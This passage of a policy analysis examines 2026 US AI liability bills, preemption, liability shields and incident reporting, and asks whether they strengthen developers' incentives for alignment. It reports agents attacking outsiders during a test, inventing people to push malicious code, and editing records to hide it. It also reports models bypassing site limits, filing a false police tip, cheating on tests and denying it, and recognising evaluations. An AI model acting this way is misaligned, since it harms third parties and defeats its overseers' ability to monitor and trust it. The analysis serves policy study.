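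| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations by IVOs and federal power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | No stronger state laws | Probably little | Proposed without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluation by unlicensed bodies, with a court able to block a model | Some state laws | Depends on how Anthropic rewrites the preemption clause | Circulated to lawmakers, with revisions promised |
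| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | No stronger state laws | Probably little at first, but approval could support a preemption defense | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) puts the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies." Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous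 model harder to stop than under current law.

Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording. The company had helped defeat the liability shield in Illinois a few months earlier, so it may not have meant to restrict lawsuits. But judges interpret the words Congress enacts, so an imprecise preemption clause can shield a company even if no one intended it to.

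The three proposals before Congress in December were Trahan's revised bill, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act still needs a careful savings clause. Of the three bills, it most resembles the FDA's review of high-risk devices, because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer that couldn't change an approved model without permission would argue, as generic drug manufacturers did, that federal law had stopped it from making its product safer. That argument gets stronger the more thoroughly a federal agency reviews the model. A strict licensing bill could block more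 lawsuits than a weak disclosure bill, even if its sponsors wanted to allow those suits.

### Proposals that add liability

Other members of Congress want to make AI developers easier to sue. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on October 7, would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

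How much a law like the CLAIM Act would help the hospital whose database an AI agent corrupted depends on what the hospital would still have to prove. If the law only confirmed that developers owe strangers a duty of care, the hospital would still have to prove carelessness. Confirming the duty would help plaintiffs in cases like the one over the Florida State shooting, where OpenAI denies having had a duty to warn, but not a hospital that can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If the law presumed carelessness, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage and how much the damage cost.

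The SAFE AI Act seems to go furthest. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft as holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If so, the hospital would have to prove that the agent broke in, that nobody had intended it to, and that the break-in caused its losses. It apparently wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so it could recover $10 million in the version of the case where negligence law gives it nothing.

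Lawyers would still argue about what "unintended" means. If the research firm had told the agent to do "whatever it takes," the developer could say the firm had accepted the risk of a break-in. The phrase also seems to exclude deliberate misuse, so a company whose model helped a criminal hack the hospital might face only ordinary negligence law.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* takes a more traditional approach. According to a summary, it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. The classification would settle a question that a federal judge answered only provisionally in the Character Technologies case. But if plaintiffs had to describe a safer design, as many states require, the claim would be hard to win when nobody knows how to make an agent reliably safe.

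Some proposals combine new duties with preemption of state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm and would displace certain state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the bill would also let states adopt stronger protections, and that its savings clause may leave a lot of room for general state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

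A federal duty of care helps victims much less if only the government can enforce it. A bill that creates such a duty, displaces state claims and gives victims no federal claim in their place is a liability shield for the developer, however demanding the duty sounds.

Several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI, partly to discourage cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. OpenAI, which had disavowed the Illinois liability shield in May, also endorsed liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, in a federal policy blueprint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint stated this as a single principle and left out the difficult part of turning it into a workable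 legal standard.

### Leniency for companies that report incidents

In November 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force reportedly urged a much narrower trade, in which regulators would go easier on companies that report AI incidents. This wouldn't affect private lawsuits. A regulator can decide not to fine a company, but a victim's right to sue comes from state tort law, and Congress or a state legislature would have to pass a law to take it away.

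Aviation has used a similar trade for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

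NASA removes names from the reports and looks for patterns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. The FAA gives up a small penalty and learns about mistakes it would probably never have discovered.

Aviation's reporting system would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes, so a report without a name is reasonably anonymous. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a reader could often guess which one had written a report. Pilots mainly fear losing their licenses, which the FAA can promise not to take. A large AI developer may worry more about being sued once victims learn what happened, and regulators can't promise to prevent that.

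Congress could reduce that worry without blocking the lawsuit. Federal law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits, but lets victims use the underlying facts. A similar rule could keep a developer's incident report out of evidence but let the hospital obtain the original logs and question the engineers. The hospital could then no longer use the report as an admission of fault, and the developer couldn't use it to hide facts.

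The July FRONTIER Act relies on a mandate instead. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred, or pay up to $1 million a day. Only officials who needed the reports could read them, but the bill has no rule against using them in lawsuits. A mandate works well when someone outside the company is likely to find out about the incident, while leniency is more useful for near misses that only the developer knows about, such as an agent that almost escaped from a test. The two can work together if the penalty is large for hiding an incident and small for reporting it promptly.

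### One national rule or fifty state courts

Supporters of preemption argue that national standards would help innovation and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers typically release the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can set policy for people who don't vote there. The federal government also knows more about some dangers, especially those involving weapons and foreign hackers. Some differences between state laws also have little point, such as California giving developers 15 days to report a serious incident while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

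A developer can handle that difference by always reporting within 72 hours. Conflicting audit rules could cost more, because several states might each require their own auditor to examine the same model. The case for one national rule is strongest for paperwork such as these reports and audits.

It is weaker for tort law. Carmakers and hotel chains already operate under fifty states' tort rules, and the basic duty to take reasonable care is much the same everywhere. Damages also compensate the victim, whereas the penalties in these bills go to the government. The July FRONTIER Act's main safety duties concern only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so they do little about an agent that does $10 million of damage to a hospital. If the hospital couldn't sue in state court, it would usually have no other remedy.

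State courts are also already operating, while a federal regulator would need time to get started. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. A regulator can also lose interest under a new administration. The July FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting state attorneys general sue over violations of the federal rules.

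Congress could set one national rule for audits and reports and still include a savings clause that explicitly preserves tort claims. This would spare developers duplicate paperwork while letting victims sue. It wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants to preserve state law. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate in September to also let states go beyond federal safety rules, and not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors agree. Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

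### Which half of the trade legislators accept

So far, legislators have been much more willing to accept the safety practices than the protection from lawsuits. California kept its certifiers but dropped the liability shield, and Illinois required audits without changing liability law. In Congress, the main House proposal would have suspended state laws on model development in its June version. The July version would have displaced only three kinds of state rule, and by December the proposal left all stronger state laws in place. Its safety duties also changed, but Trahan didn't abandon them when the preemption was removed.

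The 99–1 vote in 2025 is limited evidence of how senators would vote on a trade, because that moratorium offered no comparable federal safety rules in return for preemption. The June and July bills did offer a trade, and members of both parties sponsored them. Nobody has voted on either bill, or on any of the three that replaced them. Obernolte hasn't formally supported the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

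Like the RISE Act, all of these bills will lapse in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the versions that keep state law. But the president can veto a bill, and Bullock recalls that the Trump administration spent months trying to preempt state AI safety laws before it began to take the national security risks more seriously. The president may therefore insist on preemption before signing a bill. If he does, the savings clause will determine whether developers are exempt only from state audits and reporting rules or also from some lawsuits.

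## Whether the bargain strengthens incentives for alignment

Most of these bills assume someone can write down in advance what careful AI development involves. That is realistic for protecting a model from theft or keeping records of tests, but much less so for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended" and respects the limits people have given it. (UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for the British government.) The agent that broke into a hospital's systems while compiling a list of surgeons was misaligned in this sense, because nobody wanted the break-in.

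### Why alignment is hard to certify

No known method makes a capable model reliably aligned, so a legislature can't require developers to use one. Ball lists research on alignment and control among the safeguards that a governance scheme should encourage, but expects developers to manage these problems without ever solving them perfectly. A certifier can count a company's alignment researchers and read their papers, but it can't tell whether their work is enough.

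Tests are the obvious alternative, but each one looks for a particular failure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed case of four advanced models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. That is weak evidence about whether the same models would hack a stranger's software. A new model can also behave worse than the one it replaces. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models in simulated hacking exercises. Asking models about their conduct isn't reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another AISI test cheated on hacking tasks and that most wouldn't admit it.

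Some models also recognize tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 attacked outsiders less often in simulations than earlier Claude models. They suspect this was partly because it more often noted in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of one part of the study because it identified simulations too often for them to trust the results.

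A developer that earns a liability shield by passing tests could earn it with a model that behaves well only when it seems to be under test, even if the developer never meant to train such a model. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for harm the model causes in real use, however well it did on the tests. This is probably the best argument for liability that is specific to alignment.

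Much of the relevant care is also hard for outsiders to see. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Outsiders can confirm a pause that a company announces, but it is much harder for them to notice when a company should have paused after a worrying result it never disclosed.

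### The risk that remains after compliance

A developer can follow every required safety practice and still have a model with some chance of causing serious harm. Under a full liability shield, the public bears that remaining risk. Weil thinks the developer should bear it, because the developer decides whether to release the model and is best placed to find further precautions. Weil's examples are changes to a system's basic architecture, more research into alignment and how models work internally, and a long trial inside the company before release. A legislature would struggle to specify any of these in a statute.

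Making the developer responsible for the remaining risk also gives it a reason to delay a release. Suppose a three-month delay costs $20 million in profit and makes a $10 billion accident 0.3 percentage points less likely. The delay reduces expected damages by $30 million, so a developer that could pay the full $10 billion would wait. With a full shield, the developer wouldn't owe any damages, so it would lose $20 million by waiting and save nothing.

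Weil favors strict liability for this purpose and, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers put other people at risk.

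Liability is less effective at getting developers to fund research that helps everyone. Suppose a project costs $40 million and would reduce expected damages by $15 million at each of five developers. Together they would save $75 million, but no single developer would save enough to justify funding it alone. Ball points out that developers who share safety findings directly also risk breaking antitrust law, and suggests that a certifier or government body could pass the findings between them. That would be a benefit of certification, though a certifier could do it without a liability shield.

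### Charging for catastrophes in advance

Even strict liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest harms, because no developer could pay for them. In an essay for Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters, and proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

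Weil would use these damages to put a price on risk. If an AI system caused harm that its developer could pay for, and the same failure could plausibly have caused a catastrophe, the court would increase the award to reflect that danger, even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless.

Say a release has a 1 percent chance of leading to a break-in that costs a hospital $10 million. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion more harm than the developer could ever pay for. The uncovered part of that catastrophe costs the public $1 million on average. Since only one release in a hundred leads to the hospital accident, the court has to charge $100 million when it does. In general, the punitive award is

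chance of the catastrophe × harm the developer couldn't pay for ÷ chance of the smaller accident

| Chance of the catastrophe | Average cost to the public | Punitive damages for the hospital accident | Multiple of the hospital's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $10 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $100 million | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion | 100 |

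The size of the award depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe was, which nobody knows. The jury would have to estimate that probability even though no catastrophe occurred, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. Punitive damages of this kind therefore lack an advantage of ordinary liability, which works even when people disagree about the danger.

The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An older case, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), helps Weil more. The Court let a company collect $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip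 Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury can't punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the case, which in the hospital's lawsuit would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt. The jury can consider the danger to them only in judging how badly the defendant behaved.

A legislature might avoid some of these limits by making the developer pay a civil penalty to the government, which would also avoid giving the hospital $100 million more than it lost. The penalty would resemble a tax on dangerous releases more than tort damages. A regulator could collect such a tax without waiting for an accident, if it could estimate the danger.

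Weil also acknowledges that companies might eliminate the warning shots and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. For example, a developer could block its agents from every hospital login page. If that cut the chance of the smaller accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent without making the catastrophe less likely, the formula would require $1 billion for each remaining accident. A court might instead be lenient because the company's accidents had become rare.

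Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also make the catastrophe less likely. If a simple block on login pages would have protected the hospital, the developer would pay little or nothing extra. If the best remedy was to train the model to respect limits in general, the developer would pay much more. The distinction is sensible, but it requires a court to know which precautions would prevent a disaster that has never happened, and alignment researchers do not know this either.

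### A safety test that reached real people

The proposal also needs a victim with something to sue for. The best-documented alignment failure of 2026 hardly produced one.

In July, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

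In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and it never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also misconfigured some runs, so the task seemed impossible without breaking the rules. But the agent sometimes attacked outsiders even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

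Järviniemi and colleagues later reconstructed the situation in simulation. They edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered correctly when asked separately whether this would harm a real person. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they also answered that an attack would do real harm.

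A certificate for the version of Mythos 5 available to customers might not have covered this incident, because AISI was testing a version without the usual filters. An outside certifier would also need to run tests much like AISI's, so certification could itself cause a few incidents. A published framework might have covered even less. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the parts of Anthropic's safety policy then in force mainly addressed human misuse. Its commitments on misalignment were to apply once a model passed a capability threshold that none had yet reached.

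The maintainer lost some time and probably some sleep, and negligence law rarely compensates either loss. If the malicious code had been added to the project, companies that installed it could have had large claims. They might have sued AISI, which would probably argue that American courts had no jurisdiction over it because it is part of a foreign government. Or they might have sued Anthropic, which would answer that AISI had chosen to turn off the filters and leave the internet on. Because the code was not added, nobody would have owed much with or without a shield, and there would have been no award to which Weil's punitive damages could be added.

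The incident matters more for liability in later accidents, because a developer whose agent attacks an outside company in 2027 will find it hard to persuade a jury that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Negligence law therefore now gives developers a stronger reason to seal off their tests and monitor their agents in real time. A certifier could verify both precautions, and developers might adopt them sooner if a liability shield required them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has already built a system that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

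However, monitoring doesn't remove the underlying problem. Mythos 5 often concluded from weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. In one case it inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor reading this kind of reasoning may conclude that nothing is wrong. They write that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the behavior in an earlier Anthropic incident for that reason. A certified developer could have the monitor on its list of safety practices, satisfy the certifier and still release a model with the same habit. Strict liability would reward the developer for training the habit out, if it could work out how.

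### Unintended actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes less serious behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to get data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its own tools, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved federal, state and local government sites.

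Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains how one of these cases happened. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable."

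Anthropic itself was running Claude, so no customer had misused it. A certificate for a finished product wouldn't cover this kind of internal work, but one for the whole company might if the certifier looked at how the company runs tests. Safety frameworks written for disasters that kill dozens of people probably wouldn't cover web forms at all.

The people affected had little to sue for, and in most cases a lawyer would cost more than they could recover in damages. A website owner could claim an unpaid fee. The federal computer crime law lets some victims sue, but generally only if they lost at least $5,000 and the defendant gained access intentionally. Anthropic could argue that it did not intend to gain access.

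*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The disclosure also prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). The pressure in this case came from publicity and the government, so a supporter of the bargain can fairly point out that a shield would have changed almost nothing.

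A shield would matter more if the same habit later caused expensive damage. Small incidents are the least harmful warnings a developer will get, and how much it spends on acting on them depends partly on what it expects to owe for a large incident. A legal duty to tell affected people promptly would have helped the Philadelphia police more than a lawsuit or a certificate.

### The case against relying on lawsuits

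Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that tougher liability would make many AI systems safer. Companies facing more liability buy more insurance, so the effect on safety depends largely on whether insurers reward good precautions. Cyber insurers mostly didn't. They had little data because companies didn't have to report most attacks. They judged customers by questionnaires that missed important technical details, then set premiums largely by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing on its premium. The jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so much that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

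Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability and insurance to work poorly for most AI risks. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Insurers also don't know which safeguards work, so they may demand symbolic ones that look good in court. Self-driving cars are an exception because their crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

This criticism applies best to companies that insure most of their liability. The largest AI developers could pay many claims themselves, so they would still benefit from preventing accidents even if an insurer's questionnaire was poor. The criticism also applies to certification, because certifiers have the same shortage of data and are as unsure which safeguards work as Schwarcz and Wolff admit regulators are. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report risks and incidents, as California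 does. Governments can require this without limiting anyone's right to sue.

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, shares Ball's worry about inexpert judges and adds that society hasn't settled what it expects of AI systems. Frazier also warns that compliance can turn into "accountability theatre," with companies producing paperwork instead of safety. That risk is at least as serious for a liability shield that depends on paperwork.

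Courts are slow as well. The mass lawsuits over medical devices that Galasso and Luo studied typically lasted about seven years. An AI developer might replace its models many times in that time, and the managers who approved the release could have collected their pay and left. A regulator with the power to stop a release can act in days, although a lawsuit starts to take up a company's money and attention long before the verdict.

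Lawsuits are least useful against the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to sue. The managers responsible would die too, which should already deter them more than any verdict. If they dismiss the danger as imaginary, they won't fear having to pay damages for it either. Weil proposes punitive damages to fill this gap, but these would work only if smaller accidents came first. The practical alternative is a rule that lets somebody halt a dangerous model, which neither ordinary liability nor a liability shield provides.

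### What a developer learns and admits

A shield can affect whether a developer adopts the required practices, how hard it works beyond them, and what it discovers and discloses about its own systems. Supporters of the bargain mostly focus on adoption of the required practices, while Weil focuses on effort beyond them. The effect on what developers discover and disclose gets less attention, although alignment research depends on people noticing strange behavior and telling each other about it.

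Fear of lawsuits makes some companies less candid. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers cyber insurers send to oversee an investigation sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case a plaintiff obtains the record. They have reason to worry, since a federal court ordered Capital One to give its investigators' report to the victims' lawyers after a hacker stole data on about 100 million of the bank's customers and applicants in 2019.

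The shields in these bills would not necessarily make companies more candid, because many have an exception for recklessness, which usually depends on what the company knew. Suppose a model has a flaw with a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A cheap search of the company's logs would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. Under strict liability, a company that doesn't look would pay $50 million on average, so it searches and fixes the flaw. Under a shield with an exception for recklessness, a company that doesn't look owes nothing. If it looks, it has to spend $30 million on the fix or risk losing its protection, so it can save that money by not looking.

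Ordinary negligence law gives companies mixed incentives to look for flaws, because a court can blame a company for failing to look but may also treat what it finds as proof of carelessness. Strict liability gives a company a reason to find flaws that could hurt people later, but also a reason to keep quiet about past harm when the victims don't know whose system caused it.

| Rule | Required practices | Effort beyond them | Finding and admitting problems |
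|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law, no shield | None | Some, if a court could tell what was missing | A reason to look, but written findings help plaintiffs |
| Strict liability, no shield | None | Strong, up to what the developer can pay | A reason to look, but also to hide past harm |
| Full shield, except for recklessness | Those on the list | Little | A reason not to look, unless the list requires it |
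| Shield for misuse only | Those on the list | Unchanged for harm the model causes by itself | Mostly unchanged for that harm |

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much depends on a company's willingness to keep looking. In July it scanned about 141,000 test records and reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic found a fourth only while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A company that cared mainly about avoiding lawsuits could have stopped after the first scan. Anthropic published its results without a shield, but it has built much of its reputation on safety, and other companies might not publish theirs without one. The outside review may have made the bigger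 difference, since Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing for it.

Evidence from medicine suggests that admitting mistakes doesn't always bring more lawsuits, even when the institution remains liable. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals started telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell by about a third. The study had no comparison group, and a patient who trusts a doctor isn't much like a company whose servers were hacked by someone else's AI.

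Where fear of lawsuits does discourage sharing, a legislature can remove that fear without protecting the developer from claims over the accident itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did something similar for hacking. It protected companies from lawsuits over sharing warning signs of an attack in the approved way and exempted that sharing from antitrust law, but it did not protect them from claims that they had left their systems open to attack. A similar law for AI would let one developer warn the others that its model had learned to recognize tests, a finding that antitrust lawyers might otherwise tell it to keep private.

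### Would a shield for misuse leave alignment alone?

Ball's proposed shield covers only misuse by customers, so in principle it should preserve most of the incentive to prevent harm that a model causes by itself.

But misuse and misalignment overlap. Developers intend their models to refuse certain requests, so a model that a criminal persuades to help build a weapon is failing to do what its developer intended, even though it is obeying its user. Training a model to keep to its limits under pressure helps prevent both misuse and harm the model causes on its own. A developer that is not liable for misuse would have less reason to pay for that training, although it would still want to prevent the second kind of harm.

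Lawyers would also try to present harm that a model causes by itself as misuse. In the AISI case, a developer could describe switching off the filters as misuse. The question is harder if a thief asks an agent to copy one company's customer list and the agent then disables the whole district's power supply on its own, because the thief set the agent to work but didn't ask for anything like an outage.

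A statute could deal with most of this by defining misuse as harm of a kind the user intended. The developer whose model the thief used would then be protected from the claim over the customer list but not from the claim over the power cut. AISI didn't intend to attack a real software project, so that incident wouldn't count as misuse either. The statute should also require the developer to prove what the user intended, since the developer has the records of the conversation and the victim usually doesn't.

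Keeping existing liability for a model's own actions may not achieve much, because a victim often can't identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. A legislature could combine the misuse shield with strict liability for harm that no user intended. Developers would be protected from liability for their customers' crimes, which they can only partly prevent, and would become fully responsible for the conduct of the systems they trained. Weil's Rhode Island bill contains something close to this strict liability rule. It is doubtful that developers would accept the combination, because it might cost them more than it saved.

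### Terms that would help and terms that would hurt

The bargain is most likely to help alignment when it requires precautions that work even if the model is misaligned. A certifier can check whether a company takes such precautions, including sealing off its tests, limiting what its agents can reach and having a person ready to stop them. After its own incident, AISI similarly concluded that good containment shouldn't rely on a model choosing to stay within bounds. A developer that has neglected these precautions and has little to fear from lawsuits would become safer by accepting the bargain.

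The conditions should also cover how developers find and disclose failures. A certified developer could be required to search its records for unauthorized actions, tell the people affected within a few days, and let an outside group with full access repeat the search. It should lose protection for any failure that it knew about or would have found through the search, so that it isn't rewarded for not looking.

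The trade is least likely to help if a company can earn complete immunity for its model's own actions by passing a set of behavioral tests or publishing a plan. The tests may measure how well the model recognizes that it is being tested, and the developer would no longer have a financial reason to check. Losing that incentive would be most harmful at a rich company working on the most capable models, where the threat of damages is strongest and researchers are most likely to discover something new.

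New discoveries are also a reason to keep any shield short. If somebody finds a cheap training method next year that stops agents from attacking outsiders, a court could soon ask why a developer hadn't used it, as Judge Hand did about the tugboats' missing radios. But a developer with a three-year certificate could wait to adopt the method until the certifier updated its list.
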